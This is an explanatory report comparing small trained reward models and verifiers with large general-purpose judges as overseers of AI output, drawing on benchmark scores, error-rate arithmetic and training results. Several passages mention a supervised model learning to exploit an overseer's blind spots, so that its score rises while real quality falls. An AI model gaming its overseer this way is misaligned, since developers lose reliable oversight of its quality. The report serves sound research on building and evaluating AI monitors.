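# Small Specialised Verifiers and Large General Models as Overseers of AI Systems

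## What are the two kinds of overseer, and how is their judgment measured?

Developers of AI systems use models to check the output of other models, because people can read only a small fraction of it. An overseer is any model whose verdict on another model's output is used to train that other model (the supervised model), choose among its outputs or block them. Overseers come in two main designs. A specialised verifier is a model, usually a small one, that its developers trained on labelled examples to make one kind of judgment. A general judge is a general-purpose language model, usually a large one, that had no such training and works from a prompt that describes what to look for. Small verifiers need so little compute that developers can run them on nearly everything. General judges have broader knowledge, and developers can give them a new task by rewriting the prompt. Which design judges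 better matters in practice to anyone building a system that uses an overseer. It also matters to scalable oversight, the family of methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems reliably.

### One answer in front of each

In a school problem, Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 to Mark, buys 1 more and splits what she has equally among herself and her 2 siblings. How many does each person get? One response has three steps: 12 − 4 = 8, 8 + 1 = 9, and 9 ÷ 3 = 3. Another response has the same first two steps but divides the 9 apples between only the two siblings, gets 4.5, and concludes that each person gets 4.

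Skywork, a Chinese AI developer, uses this problem in the 2024 model card for *Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2*, a specialised verifier with 8 billion parameters (8B). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The verifier receives the question and one response, and returns one number. It returned 13.69 for the right answer and −9.19 for the wrong one. It does not explain its scores or show that the error is in the third step.

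A general judge receives a page of instructions before it judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark on which models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 act as judge. The prompt contains the user's question and two answers. The judge must write its own answer before looking at the others, compare both with its own, correct any mistakes, and consider helpfulness, relevance and concision. It then writes several paragraphs and finishes with one of five verdicts, which range from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better".

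Skywork also published a written judgment of the apple problem by a 70B model. The model is a hybrid, because Skywork fine-tuned it on comparisons but its input and output look like a general judge's. When it rated each response alone on a scale of 1 to 5, it gave the right answer a 5 and the wrong answer a 4. Its critique of the wrong answer identified the error (three people share the apples, not two) and gave the correct result. Skywork warns that the model learned to rate single responses from only a few hundred hand-labelled examples, all in Chinese. This is only one case, but anyone who saw only the grade would have accepted a wrong answer even though the model had found the error.

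### The main types

The verifier that returned 13.69 is a scalar reward model: it outputs a single number for the quality of a response and no written reasoning. Its training data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for such models, set out the standard recipe, which rests on a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that A is the preferred one is

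P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

and, when the label does favour A, the training loss on that pair is

loss = log(1 + exp(b − a)),

which is minus the logarithm of the probability above. Suppose an untrained verifier gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. Had the label favoured B, the loss would have been 1.17. Training adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the average loss over all pairs, which pushes preferred responses up and the others down, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently has the wrong way round.

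The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A scalar reward model therefore has no built-in pass mark, and its raw scores mean little when compared with another model's. For example, Skywork's 27B reward model gave the correct answer to the apples question 0.56 and the 8B model gave it 13.69, but both ranked it above the wrong answer. Using such a model to accept or reject answers requires choosing a threshold on labelled data. The formula also converts gaps into probabilities, which can be extreme. The 27B model's gap of about 9.1 implies a one in 8,600 chance that its ranking is wrong, and the 8B model's gap of 22.9 implies a one in 8.6 billion chance. These probabilities are credible only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

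When a question has a known answer, a verifier can compare the response with it. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as a function of three inputs (the question, the supervised model's response and the reference answer) that returns 1 if the response agrees with the reference and 0 if it does not. Simple rule-based checkers do this by matching strings, which easily fails when a correct answer is written in a different form. In one of the benchmark's physics cases, the reference answer for a particle's path is y = (2/3)x − 20/3, and a response that ends in 3y = 2x − 20 describes the same line. Developers can give the verifier either the final answer alone, extracted by a script, or the whole response, which in this benchmark averages 4,553 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. A verifier of this type can work with much less knowledge than the supervised model because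 somebody else has already solved the problem, but it can't help with problems nobody has solved.

Other verifiers score each step of a solution. For the wrong apples answer, a good one would return scores of about 0.98, 0.97 and 0.05, because the subtraction and addition are correct and the division is wrong. Developers usually combine the scores into one by multiplying them or taking the lowest. Step scoring suits long solutions, where there may be one wrong step among forty correct ones, but training the verifier requires a label for every step instead of one for the whole solution.

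General judges differ mostly in what their prompts ask for. Malik and colleagues tried two formats with each of their judges, asking it either to pick the best of four responses or to rate each response separately from 1 to 10. The ratings tended to produce ties. Liu and colleagues avoid this by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so a judge that assigns 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8 yields 7.4. A prompt can also ask for the verdict alone or for reasoning first. A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict is called a reasoning judge. It can be any size, with or without special training, so the label can apply to both verifiers and general judges.

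### What people do with a verdict

In training, the overseer's verdict becomes a reward. Liu and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The supervised model writes eight responses to a prompt, the overseer scores each one, and the training step makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Over many thousands of prompts, the supervised model has many chances to find responses that the overseer scores too highly. This can lead to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

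Selection does not change the supervised model. In best-of-n, the model writes n responses to the same prompt, and the user gets the one the overseer scores highest. The overseer has to rank a handful of responses from a model that has not adapted to the overseer's mistakes.

In deployment, the overseer's verdict decides whether an output is released, sent to a person or blocked. Scientific conferences now check references this way, because language models invent plausible ones. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, reports that the machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, and that the organisers acknowledged a significant rate of false alarms.

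An overseer that is good at picking the best response can be poor for training a model. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models both to pick the best of 16 responses and to train an 8B model whose average score on a set of tasks started at 54.1. One reward model scored 72.9 on their benchmark and did very well at selection, but the model trained on its rewards reached only 54.5. Another scored 55.6 on the benchmark and did worse at selection, but the model trained on its rewards reached 60.7. Choosing between the two by benchmark accuracy alone would therefore have given the worse training result. The difference arose largely because the second reward model was built from the same parent model as the system it was training, and the first was not.

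### Size, training and thinking time

A typical comparison is between a small trained verifier that answers at once and a very large judge without specialised training that reasons at length. The two differ in size, specialised training, and the amount of reasoning before the verdict, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. Liu and colleagues separated these factors most cleanly, by holding size fixed. They had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without written reasoning, choose the better of two responses, before and after training on such choices. The percentages show how often it agreed with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

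| Qwen3-8B as judge | Verdict at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| After specialised training | 90.0 | 94.8 |

Training added about ten points, thinking added about five, and the two together added very nearly the sum. The ten-point figure somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because gpt-oss-120b both wrote the training labels and served as the gold judge, the stronger model whose judgments an experiment treats as the truth. The trained versions had therefore learned the preferences of the model that graded them.

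The judge's agreement with the gold judge also depends on how long it reasons. In a related test, the same team trained Qwen3-8B to score single responses after short, medium or long reasoning. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 79.9 with about 43 tokens of reasoning, 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. The team's reasoning judges occupied as many machines as the training they supervised, so even a small overseer can be expensive to run. Some tests leave no room for reasoning. In one part of VerifyBench, Li and colleagues capped the overseer's output at eight tokens, and several reasoning models returned no valid verdict. Their blank rows in the results reflect the cap and don't measure their judgment.

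Larger reward models trained with the same recipe score steadily but moderately higher. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the 8B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on the same data, and they scored 72.8 and 76.1 on RewardBench 2. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports averages over seven benchmarks of 70.9, 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3 for reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B. Better training data can improve scores more than greater size does. Skywork's older 8B reward model, trained on 80,000 preference pairs, scores 73.1 on RewardBench 2. Its successor, of the same size and from the same Llama family, was trained on 26 million more carefully chosen pairs and scores 84.1. That gain is eleven points, compared with about three from making Malik and colleagues' model almost nine times larger.

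Some people confuse the two kinds by calling an overseer specialised when it is only a small general model with a narrow prompt and no training for the task. Kim and colleagues tested four such overseers, Qwen3 models of 4B to 32B parameters, by asking them whether citations were real. The smaller ones flagged more than 95% of entries as fabricated, so their verdicts carried almost no information. This is evidence against small models with narrow prompts, but we can't infer from it how a small model trained on labelled citations would perform.

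The other habit is to train on larger models' verdicts, as many small verifiers do. This is a form of distillation (training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one). GPT-4o labelled one of the two data sets that Malik and colleagues used, about 270,000 pairs. For Skywork-Reward-V2, people checked a core set of examples under a strict protocol, and a group of large models then labelled more pairs using those examples as a reference. The last and largest stage covered tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. When a small verifier is compared with a large judge, the judge is therefore often the model that labelled the verifier's training data, or a close relative of that model. If the small verifier wins, the result shows that a small model can hold the large model's knowledge for this task, but not that anyone could have built the verifier without the large model.

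### Counting the errors

An overseer that only ranks responses doesn't accept or reject them, so researchers measure how often it ranks the right response first. Random guessing would score 50% with two responses and 25% with four, the number Malik and colleagues use in most of their benchmark. A score of 70% is therefore further above chance with four responses than with two.

For a yes-or-no verdict there are two ways to be wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that the overseer passes. The false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it fails. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, who had 15 language models check one another's solutions, use the complements of these rates and average them into a balanced accuracy:

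balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of good outputs accepted + share of bad outputs rejected)

Balanced accuracy averages an overseer's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers, so an overseer can't score well by giving every answer the same verdict. If nine answers in ten are wrong, an overseer that rejects everything has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss.

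Balanced accuracy can also be high when most of the answers a verifier accepts are wrong. For example, if 100 of 1,000 answers are correct, a verifier that accepts 90% of the correct ones and rejects 80% of the wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 85%. But it accepts 90 correct answers and 180 wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 180 | 720 | 900 |
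| All answers | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

It passes 90 correct and 180 wrong answers, so only a third of what it passes is right. With p for the share of all answers that are correct, the general rule is

share of accepted answers that are right = p × (1 − false rejection rate) / [p × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate].

If half of the 1,000 answers had been correct, the same verifier would have passed 450 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, so 82% of the answers it passed would have been correct. Its error rates would be unchanged, but there would be fewer wrong answers for it to pass. When correct answers are rare, the share of passed answers that are correct depends mostly on the false acceptance rate. In the original example, cutting that rate from 20% to 5% raises the share from 33% to 67%, whereas eliminating false rejections raises it only to 36%.

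This tends to be hard to see in test sets, because their builders mix good and bad responses in roughly equal parts. Zhou and colleagues aimed for four correct and four incorrect responses per problem and model, and 45% of the responses in VerifyBench are correct. An even mix is sensible for measuring the two error rates, but the results are a poor guide to what share of the responses an overseer passes in real use will be correct.

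How much the mixture matters depends on how people use the verdict. When the verdict is a training reward of 1 or 0, it matters how much more often correct answers earn the reward than wrong ones. That difference is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, or 0.7 for the verifier above, and it does not depend on how many answers are correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports on training runs with varying rates of false acceptance and false rejection in the rewards. With both rates at 5%, the supervised model's performance on unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) peaked at 0.892. With both at 30%, it peaked at 0.869. It dropped to 0.781 only when both reached 50%, which makes the verdict a coin toss. These are mostly single runs, and random errors do less harm than a consistent blind spot, which a supervised model can learn to exploit.

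In deployment, the share of an overseer's flags that are right depends heavily on how common bad items are. Kim and colleagues assume that about 2% of the citations a conference receives are fabricated, compared with more than half of those in their test sets. The overseer here flags fabricated citations, so a false alarm, which they call a false positive, is a false rejection in the terms above. Among the independent tools they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, had the highest share of correct flags. It caught 48% of the fabricated citations and wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones. In a set of 1,000 citations with 20 fabrications, it would make about 10 correct flags and 49 false alarms, so about 16% of its flags would be right. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the fabrications but also flagged 70% of the real citations. In the same set, fewer than 3% of its flags would be right,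 and a person would have to check about 700 citations.

These rates all depend on how the overseer is tested. When Kim and colleagues reworded the prompt in four ways for four general judges, each judge's false-alarm rate moved by 10 to 37 percentage points, but the ranking of the judges hardly changed. Rankings of general judges may therefore hold when the prompt changes, but anyone relying on an error rate has to measure it with the prompt and the kind of material the overseer will face in use.

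## Which predicts better what people prefer, a small reward model or a frontier model?

The best small reward models judge general quality at least as well as the general-purpose models that researchers have tested on the same material. General-purpose models do better when judging requires reasoning, especially in mathematics. Much of the evidence comes from RewardBench 2, on which Skywork's 8B reward model averages 84.1, compared with 79.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both general-purpose models date from 2025, but *VERA* (October 2026), a study of judge reliability, still lists them among its reference scores for prompted models.

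### What the benchmark asks

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. For most of them, an overseer sees one good response and three bad ones and has to score the good one highest, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are questions real users typed to a chatbot, and no earlier benchmark had used them. Malik and colleagues collected responses from 20 models and sorted good from bad by a different method in each of six domains.

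Factuality (475 prompts) includes only responses on which two language model judges agreed. Precise instruction following (160) adds a constraint that a short program can check, such as "Answer without the letter u". Mathematics (183) ranges from school geometry to university calculus and chemistry. Safety (450) tests whether the overseer prefers a refusal when refusing is right and an answer when it is not. In focus (495), the bad responses answer a version of the prompt that a language model slightly altered, so they read well but don't answer the original question. Ties (102) has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The overseer has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and gets more credit if its scores for the right answers are close together. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so the 102 ties prompts count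 as much as the 495 focus prompts.

Most of these labels record whether a response is correct, safe or relevant, rather than which response users liked better. The PPE Preference benchmark uses people's own choices between two responses. The small model leads older general judges there too, but by about 10 points, compared with about 19 over the same judges on RewardBench 2. Liu and colleagues, the Skywork team, report scores of 77.3 for their 8B model, 67.7 for GPT-4o and 67.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even their 0.6B model scored 65.3.

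### Where the small model leads

| RewardBench 2 domain | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The reward model scores 18 points higher than Gemini on focus and about 9 higher on factuality and safety, but 12 lower on mathematics. Most of its lead over Claude Opus 4 comes from precise instructions and focus.

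The focus result is less impressive than it looks, because an overseer can identify the bad responses with a shallow method. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) had language models read a response, guess the instruction behind it, and score the response by how many words the guess shared with the real instruction. With this method, a general model with only 270 million parameters picked the right focus response 51% of the time, compared with 15% when it rated responses directly. Qwen3-32B rose from 56% to 76%. On mathematics, the method left small models close to chance. A score of 98.4 on focus therefore shows that a reward model can detect when a response has missed the question, which is useful in practice but doesn't require following a hard argument.

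Skywork's model and Gemini differ in size, training and thinking time. Published results for one 8B model, Qwen3-8B, separate the effects of training from those of thinking time. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports Qwen3-8B's scores as a prompted judge with and without written thinking, and Liu and colleagues trained a reward model from the same model.

| Qwen3-8B | Factuality | Focus | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Mean of four |
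|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no thinking | 45.3 | 74.0 | 58.1 | 34.7 | 53.0 |
| Prompted, thinking | 52.8 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 46.7 | 64.8 |
| Trained as a reward model | 79.8 | 96.4 | 77.0 | 49.1 | 75.6 |

Thinking added 21 points on mathematics, enough to pass the trained version, and only 6 to 8 on factuality and focus, where training added far more. The contrast between Skywork's model and Gemini thus appears again between two versions of one small model, so size alone can't explain it. (The table leaves out safety, where published scores for prompted or lightly tuned versions of Qwen3-8B run from 41% to 81%.)

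The scores of small prompted judges depend heavily on the procedure, and small models need the training to be competitive. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B averaged only 32% on the same four domains when it rated one response at a time and could write at most 512 tokens. Eleven of their 13 untrained models, all of 8B or less, did worse than guessing under that procedure, probably because many ratings were tied or unusable.

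### How Skywork trained it

Liu and colleagues started from preference pairs in more than 40 public collections. They argued that such data is often narrow, carelessly checked or labelled by other models, and that these flaws had held reward models back more than the models' size or design.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. The annotators who checked the core set in each round had to use a search engine for factual claims, and for code they had a language model run it. They could consult strong models too, but the final decision was theirs. The team then trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-checked ones, and went looking for more pairs like those it handled badly. The number of similar pairs to fetch, k, depended on p, the probability that the reward model assigned to the human choice:

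k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5.

Eight new pairs were added for each pair that the model ranked wrongly, four for each pair it ranked correctly with 60% confidence, and one for each pair it ranked correctly with 95% confidence. Several large models then voted on the labels of the new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as a guide.

In the automatic second stage, a pair could keep its original label if the current reward model agreed with it. If the reward model disagreed, the large models judged the pair again. Another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided an extra filter. Of 40 million pairs, 26 million survived. Many of the other 14 million seem to have had their labels backwards. When the team flipped the labels on discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the score on RewardBench 2 rose from 84.1 to 86.5.

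Liu and colleagues also measured how much human annotators contributed, by repeating one early round with parts of the process removed. Filtering by large models alone improved the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking improved it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, and annotators with the full rules, search engines and model assistance raised it to 74.2. This suggests that Skywork's model is more than a compressed copy of the large models that labelled most of its data, since those models improved it very little until they had human-checked examples to follow.

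### How small can it be?

Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on the same data at several sizes, which isolates the effect of size. All four versions here started from Qwen3 models.

| RewardBench 2 domain | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 34.0 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 72.9 |
| Factuality | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| Focus | 79.4 | 88.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Safety | 84.4 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 94.0 |
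| Precise instructions | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 49.1 |
| Mathematics | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 77.0 |
| Average | 61.3 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 78.2 |

Size helps most with ties (39 points) and factuality (22 points). The factuality gain may come from larger models remembering more facts. Mathematics scores rise by only 5 points over a thirteenfold increase in size, and focus scores stop improving at 4B parameters.

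The choice of parent model can matter more than another doubling in size. The version that scores 84.1 was built on Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen3 version of the same size, trained on the same data, scores about six points less, mostly because it is much worse on precise instructions and ties. Malik and colleagues similarly found that their reward models built on a 7B Qwen model beat their 70B Llama ones on mathematics, which fits the Qwen models' strength in that subject.

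An overseer can be smaller still if its job is narrower. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, used ModernBERT, a 400-million-parameter model that reads text in both directions and fills in missing words. Pan gave it a question and two responses, followed by a sentence stating which response was better with the number left blank, and the model filled in the number. Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety. On the older and easier RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, they scored 78.8, 91.2 and 89.3 respectively, an average of 86.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also averaged 86.4, scoring higher on chat and lower on reasoning and safety. A 70B reward model averaged 91.0.

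Two things make the tiny models look better than they are. They saw both responses at once, which the official test doesn't allow for reward models, and their scores assume that someone knows which specialist to use. A single 400-million-parameter model that Pan trained on all three subjects scored only 75.6, compared with 78.4 for specialists with 150 million parameters each. The specialists did worst on conversation, which is also where a preferred answer is least well defined.

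### Newer general judges

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested newer judges on RewardBench 2: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in three sizes, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5. With its reasoning mode switched off, each judge rated every response separately, writing a short explanation and then a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Full-size GPT-5.4 got 71.7% of the examples right with one call per response.

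Coarse ratings explain much of that low figure. In 20.4% of the examples, two or more responses tied for the highest rating, and Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error. A Stanford database of item-level results on Malik and colleagues' benchmark instead gives partial credit, with half a point for a two-way tie. Under that rule, the ratings could have scored as much as ten percentage points higher. A reward model that outputs scores as fine-grained as 13.69 or −9.19 almost never produces a tie.

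Averaging eight ratings of each response raised GPT-5.4's score to 81.5% and cut ties to 4.5%. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised the score to 83.6%. For mathematics, that sentence was an instruction to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. With both changes, Haiku 4.5 scored highest, at 85.8%, for about a quarter of the cost. Sending only the doubtful cases from a small judge to a large one did not beat these two changes. Neither change altered the models' size or training, so the gains come from less noisy ratings and clearer instructions.

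The added sentence told the judge which domain each example came from, a hint the reward model never had. With a single call, it raised the judge's score by 12 points on mathematics and 3 on safety. The safety gain suggests that a trained verifier does better partly because it has learned the task's conventions, such as when a refusal counts as the right answer, and that a general judge can pick up some of these from one sentence.

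It would be a mistake to set 85.8 beside Skywork's 84.1 and call the race for Haiku, because the two figures are different averages. Lail and Markham left out the ties domain and gave every example equal weight, so focus and factuality make up 55% of their score and precise instructions 9%. Applying both rules to the published scores in the five remaining domains gives this:

| Overseer | Every example counts equally | Every domain counts equally |
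|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 89.2 | 84.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, added sentence, eight calls | 85.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.4, added sentence, eight calls | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.9 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4, one call | 71.7 | 65.8 |

The reward model stays ahead under both rules, by more than three points under the first and by less than one under the second, a lead too small to mean much. The choice of rule also reverses the order of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The results still differ by subject, with Haiku leading the reward model by 12 points on mathematics (89.6 to 77.6) and trailing it by 16 on focus.

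Neither *VERA* nor Lail and Markham tested a frontier model from late 2026 with reasoning on. Reasoning added ten points to prompted Qwen3-8B's score across five domains. It would probably add less to a stronger judge that already averages eight ratings, since reasoning and averaging both reduce noise. But Haiku, a cheap model, already scores within a point of Skywork under equal domain weights with reasoning off. The best current judges would very likely pass 84.1 with reasoning on, which would leave price as the small model's remaining advantage.

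### When trained judges lose

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four general models with eight that other teams had trained as judges, and found no consistent advantage for the trained judges. The general model DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model trained to reason at length, had an average rank of 3.8 across four benchmarks, compared with 5.2 for the best trained judge, a 32B model. DeepSeek-R1-70B beat all eight judges on three of the benchmarks and was less than a point behind on the fourth, the original RewardBench.

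Thinking time explains much of this. Two of the trained judges had 70B parameters, the same as Llama-3.3-70B, a general model with no training in long reasoning. They beat Llama by six points on the original RewardBench, but by less than three points or not at all on the other three benchmarks. DeepSeek's reasoning version beat Llama on all four, including by nearly 12 points on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small differences in content.

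Qian and colleagues then trained a judge that outranked every model in the comparison. They had several large models assess a pair of responses independently, discuss their disagreements and settle on a verdict. They kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdicts matched the human label and trained Qwen3-14B to write such a discussion by itself. After further training with reinforcement learning, its accuracy on RM-Bench was 87.5%, up from 72.3% before this training. Training the same model on the verdicts alone gave 76.3%. The gain therefore came much more from training in how to reason about a pair than from the labels. The panel of large models still did better than the trained judge on the original RewardBench, 94.5% to 91.3%.

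The study tested eight trained judges, but not Skywork-Reward-V2, and it tested no frontier model, so it doesn't show how the best trained judge compares with the best general model. Liu and colleagues report that their 8B reward model scored 96.4 on the original RewardBench, 92.8 on RM-Bench and 80.0 on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. Qian and colleagues' judge scored about five points lower on each. The two teams used different procedures, but their scores for an older reward model that both tested differed by at most four points, so the procedures probably explain only part of the lead.

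Scalar reward models also score each response separately, so the order of the answers can't affect their scores. Order can affect judges that compare two answers side by side. When Qian and colleagues swapped the order of the answers on JudgeBench, DeepSeek chose the same answer in both orders for only 72% of pairs, and the right answer in both orders for only 53%.

Even Skywork's model scores lower on JudgeBench than a reasoning judge given enough thinking time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, scored 74.8 at its low setting and 86.2 at its high one, which differ only in thinking time. The reward model scored 80.0. At the high setting, o3-mini got every coding pair right, compared with 78.6% for the reward model, but it scored nine points lower than the reward model on knowledge questions.

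### From a benchmark lead to a useful overseer

A model can lead a benchmark because its developers tuned it to that test or because its training data overlapped with it. There are signs of this on the original RewardBench, where Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models shared a base model or had very similar training data. They also found that raising scores there from about 80 to above 90 brought no consistent gains on other tests. RewardBench 2 was new when Skywork trained its second generation, and most of its prompts had never been public, so leakage is less of a concern for Skywork's score of 84.1 than it would be for the score of a model trained today.

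A reward model can also learn to favour responses that merely look good. RM-Bench tests for this with pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. An earlier 70B reward model fell from 80.0 on ordinary pairs to 54.0 on these, barely above chance. Skywork's 8B model fell from 95.0 to 86.5. Its 0.6B version, trained on the same data, scored 54.8 on the harder pairs, about the same as the older 70B model, so greater size seems to help a model resist style.

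How useful a benchmark score is for choosing a reward model depends on what the model will be used for. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven test sets. The correlation between a model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87, and the benchmark's factuality domain was the best predictor. Someone who wants an overseer for best-of-n can more or less choose the model with the highest score.

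When Malik and colleagues used reward models to train their own institute's Tulu 3 8B, by contrast, a reward model's lineage mattered more than its benchmark score. Reward models that shared Tulu's lineage and had been trained on prompts similar to those in the run produced about equally good results, with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5. When the reward model came from a different parent, even another branch of the same Llama family, the supervised model often improved very little, whatever the reward model's score. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those in the run also did badly, though the effect was weaker. The gap persisted when the team changed how far training could move the model from its starting point, and other benchmarks predicted the outcome no better.

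A developer therefore can't download the top-ranked reward model and expect it to train a model of different origin well. Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe to train a new verifier from the developer's own model. That removes part of the price advantage, and Skywork's recipe requires 26 million curated pairs. Malik and colleagues didn't test general judges in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether a large prompted judge has the same problem.

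Accuracy on fixed examples is also an unreliable guide to training results for judges that write text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares trained judges that answer immediately with ones that think first. The thinking judges were more accurate on fixed examples, but in seven of eight matched settings, a learned gold judge preferred the models trained against the judges that answered immediately. In one test, an early version of a judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also gave better training results than a later, more accurate version. The cause is uncertain because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold judge's preferences may have shifted on unfamiliar outputs.

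## Which is better at checking answers and proofs?

Small specialised verifiers do well at comparing an answer with a known correct one, beating most of the general judges researchers have tested. Proofs are harder to check because there is usually nothing to compare them with. On most proof tests, frontier models beat small trained verifiers. The small verifiers match or beat frontier models mainly on material that closely resembles their own training data. Most models of either kind are worse at rejecting flawed proofs than at accepting sound ones.

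### Comparing with a known answer

Li and colleagues used VerifyBench, a set of 3,989 expert questions in four sciences, to compare general and specialised overseers. The general judges were Qwen2.5 models with 7B to 32B parameters, and the specialised verifiers were xVerify models with 0.5B to 9B. Each overseer received the question, the reference answer and the whole response, and could output at most eight tokens, which ruled out reasoning. The table gives the range of accuracy within each family.

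| Subject | xVerify, 0.5B to 9B | Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79.6–83.0 | 78.2–81.0 |
| Physics | 91.6–93.8 | 86.7–95.4 |
| Chemistry | 94.8–96.4 | 85.6–90.1 |
| Biology | 86.8–90.0 | 54.6–68.7 |
| Overall | 88.8–91.0 | 83.5–85.3 |

Training mattered more than size here. The smallest xVerify model beat a general judge 64 times its size by three points overall. Most of the lead comes from chemistry and biology, perhaps because a right answer there can have several names, such as NaCl and sodium chloride. The two families scored similarly in mathematics, and the 32B general judge beat every xVerify model in physics. The overall figures match the subject scores only if biology counted about a quarter as much as each other subject. If all subjects counted equally, the best xVerify model would lead the best general judge by ten points instead of six.

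The two families also made different mistakes. The 7B and 14B general judges accepted 94% and 92% of the correct answers, while the xVerify models accepted 85% to 89%. Since 45% of the responses are correct, the accuracy figures imply that the 7B general judge also accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers, compared with about 6% for the 8B xVerify model. The xVerify model would be the better source of training rewards, because 1 minus the sum of its two error rates is 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the general judge. But the general judge's leniency may depend on the set-up. When Li and colleagues raised the output limit to 4,000 tokens, the same judge accepted only 76% of the correct answers.

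Reasoning judges could also compete under the higher limit. The general model Qwen3-14B reached 91.1%, level with the best xVerify model at 90.9%. But Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reached only 84% to 85%, and two small specialised verifiers that write out their reasoning did worse still, at 79% and 82%. Thinking time can therefore make up for a lack of training on this task, but not reliably. All the general judges in this comparison are open models from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how a frontier model would do.

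*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a later family of verifiers for the same job, with 3B, 7B and 32B parameters. Its developers collected 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models and discarded those on which three Qwen2.5 judges agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest under several prompts. Responses that got the same verdict every time became training data. People labelled the disputed ones, and the most informative of those went into a test set.

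| Overseer, answering without reasoning | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| CompassVerifier, 32B | 90.8 |
| CompassVerifier, 7B | 87.5 |
| CompassVerifier, 3B | 85.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, prompted only | 57.9 |

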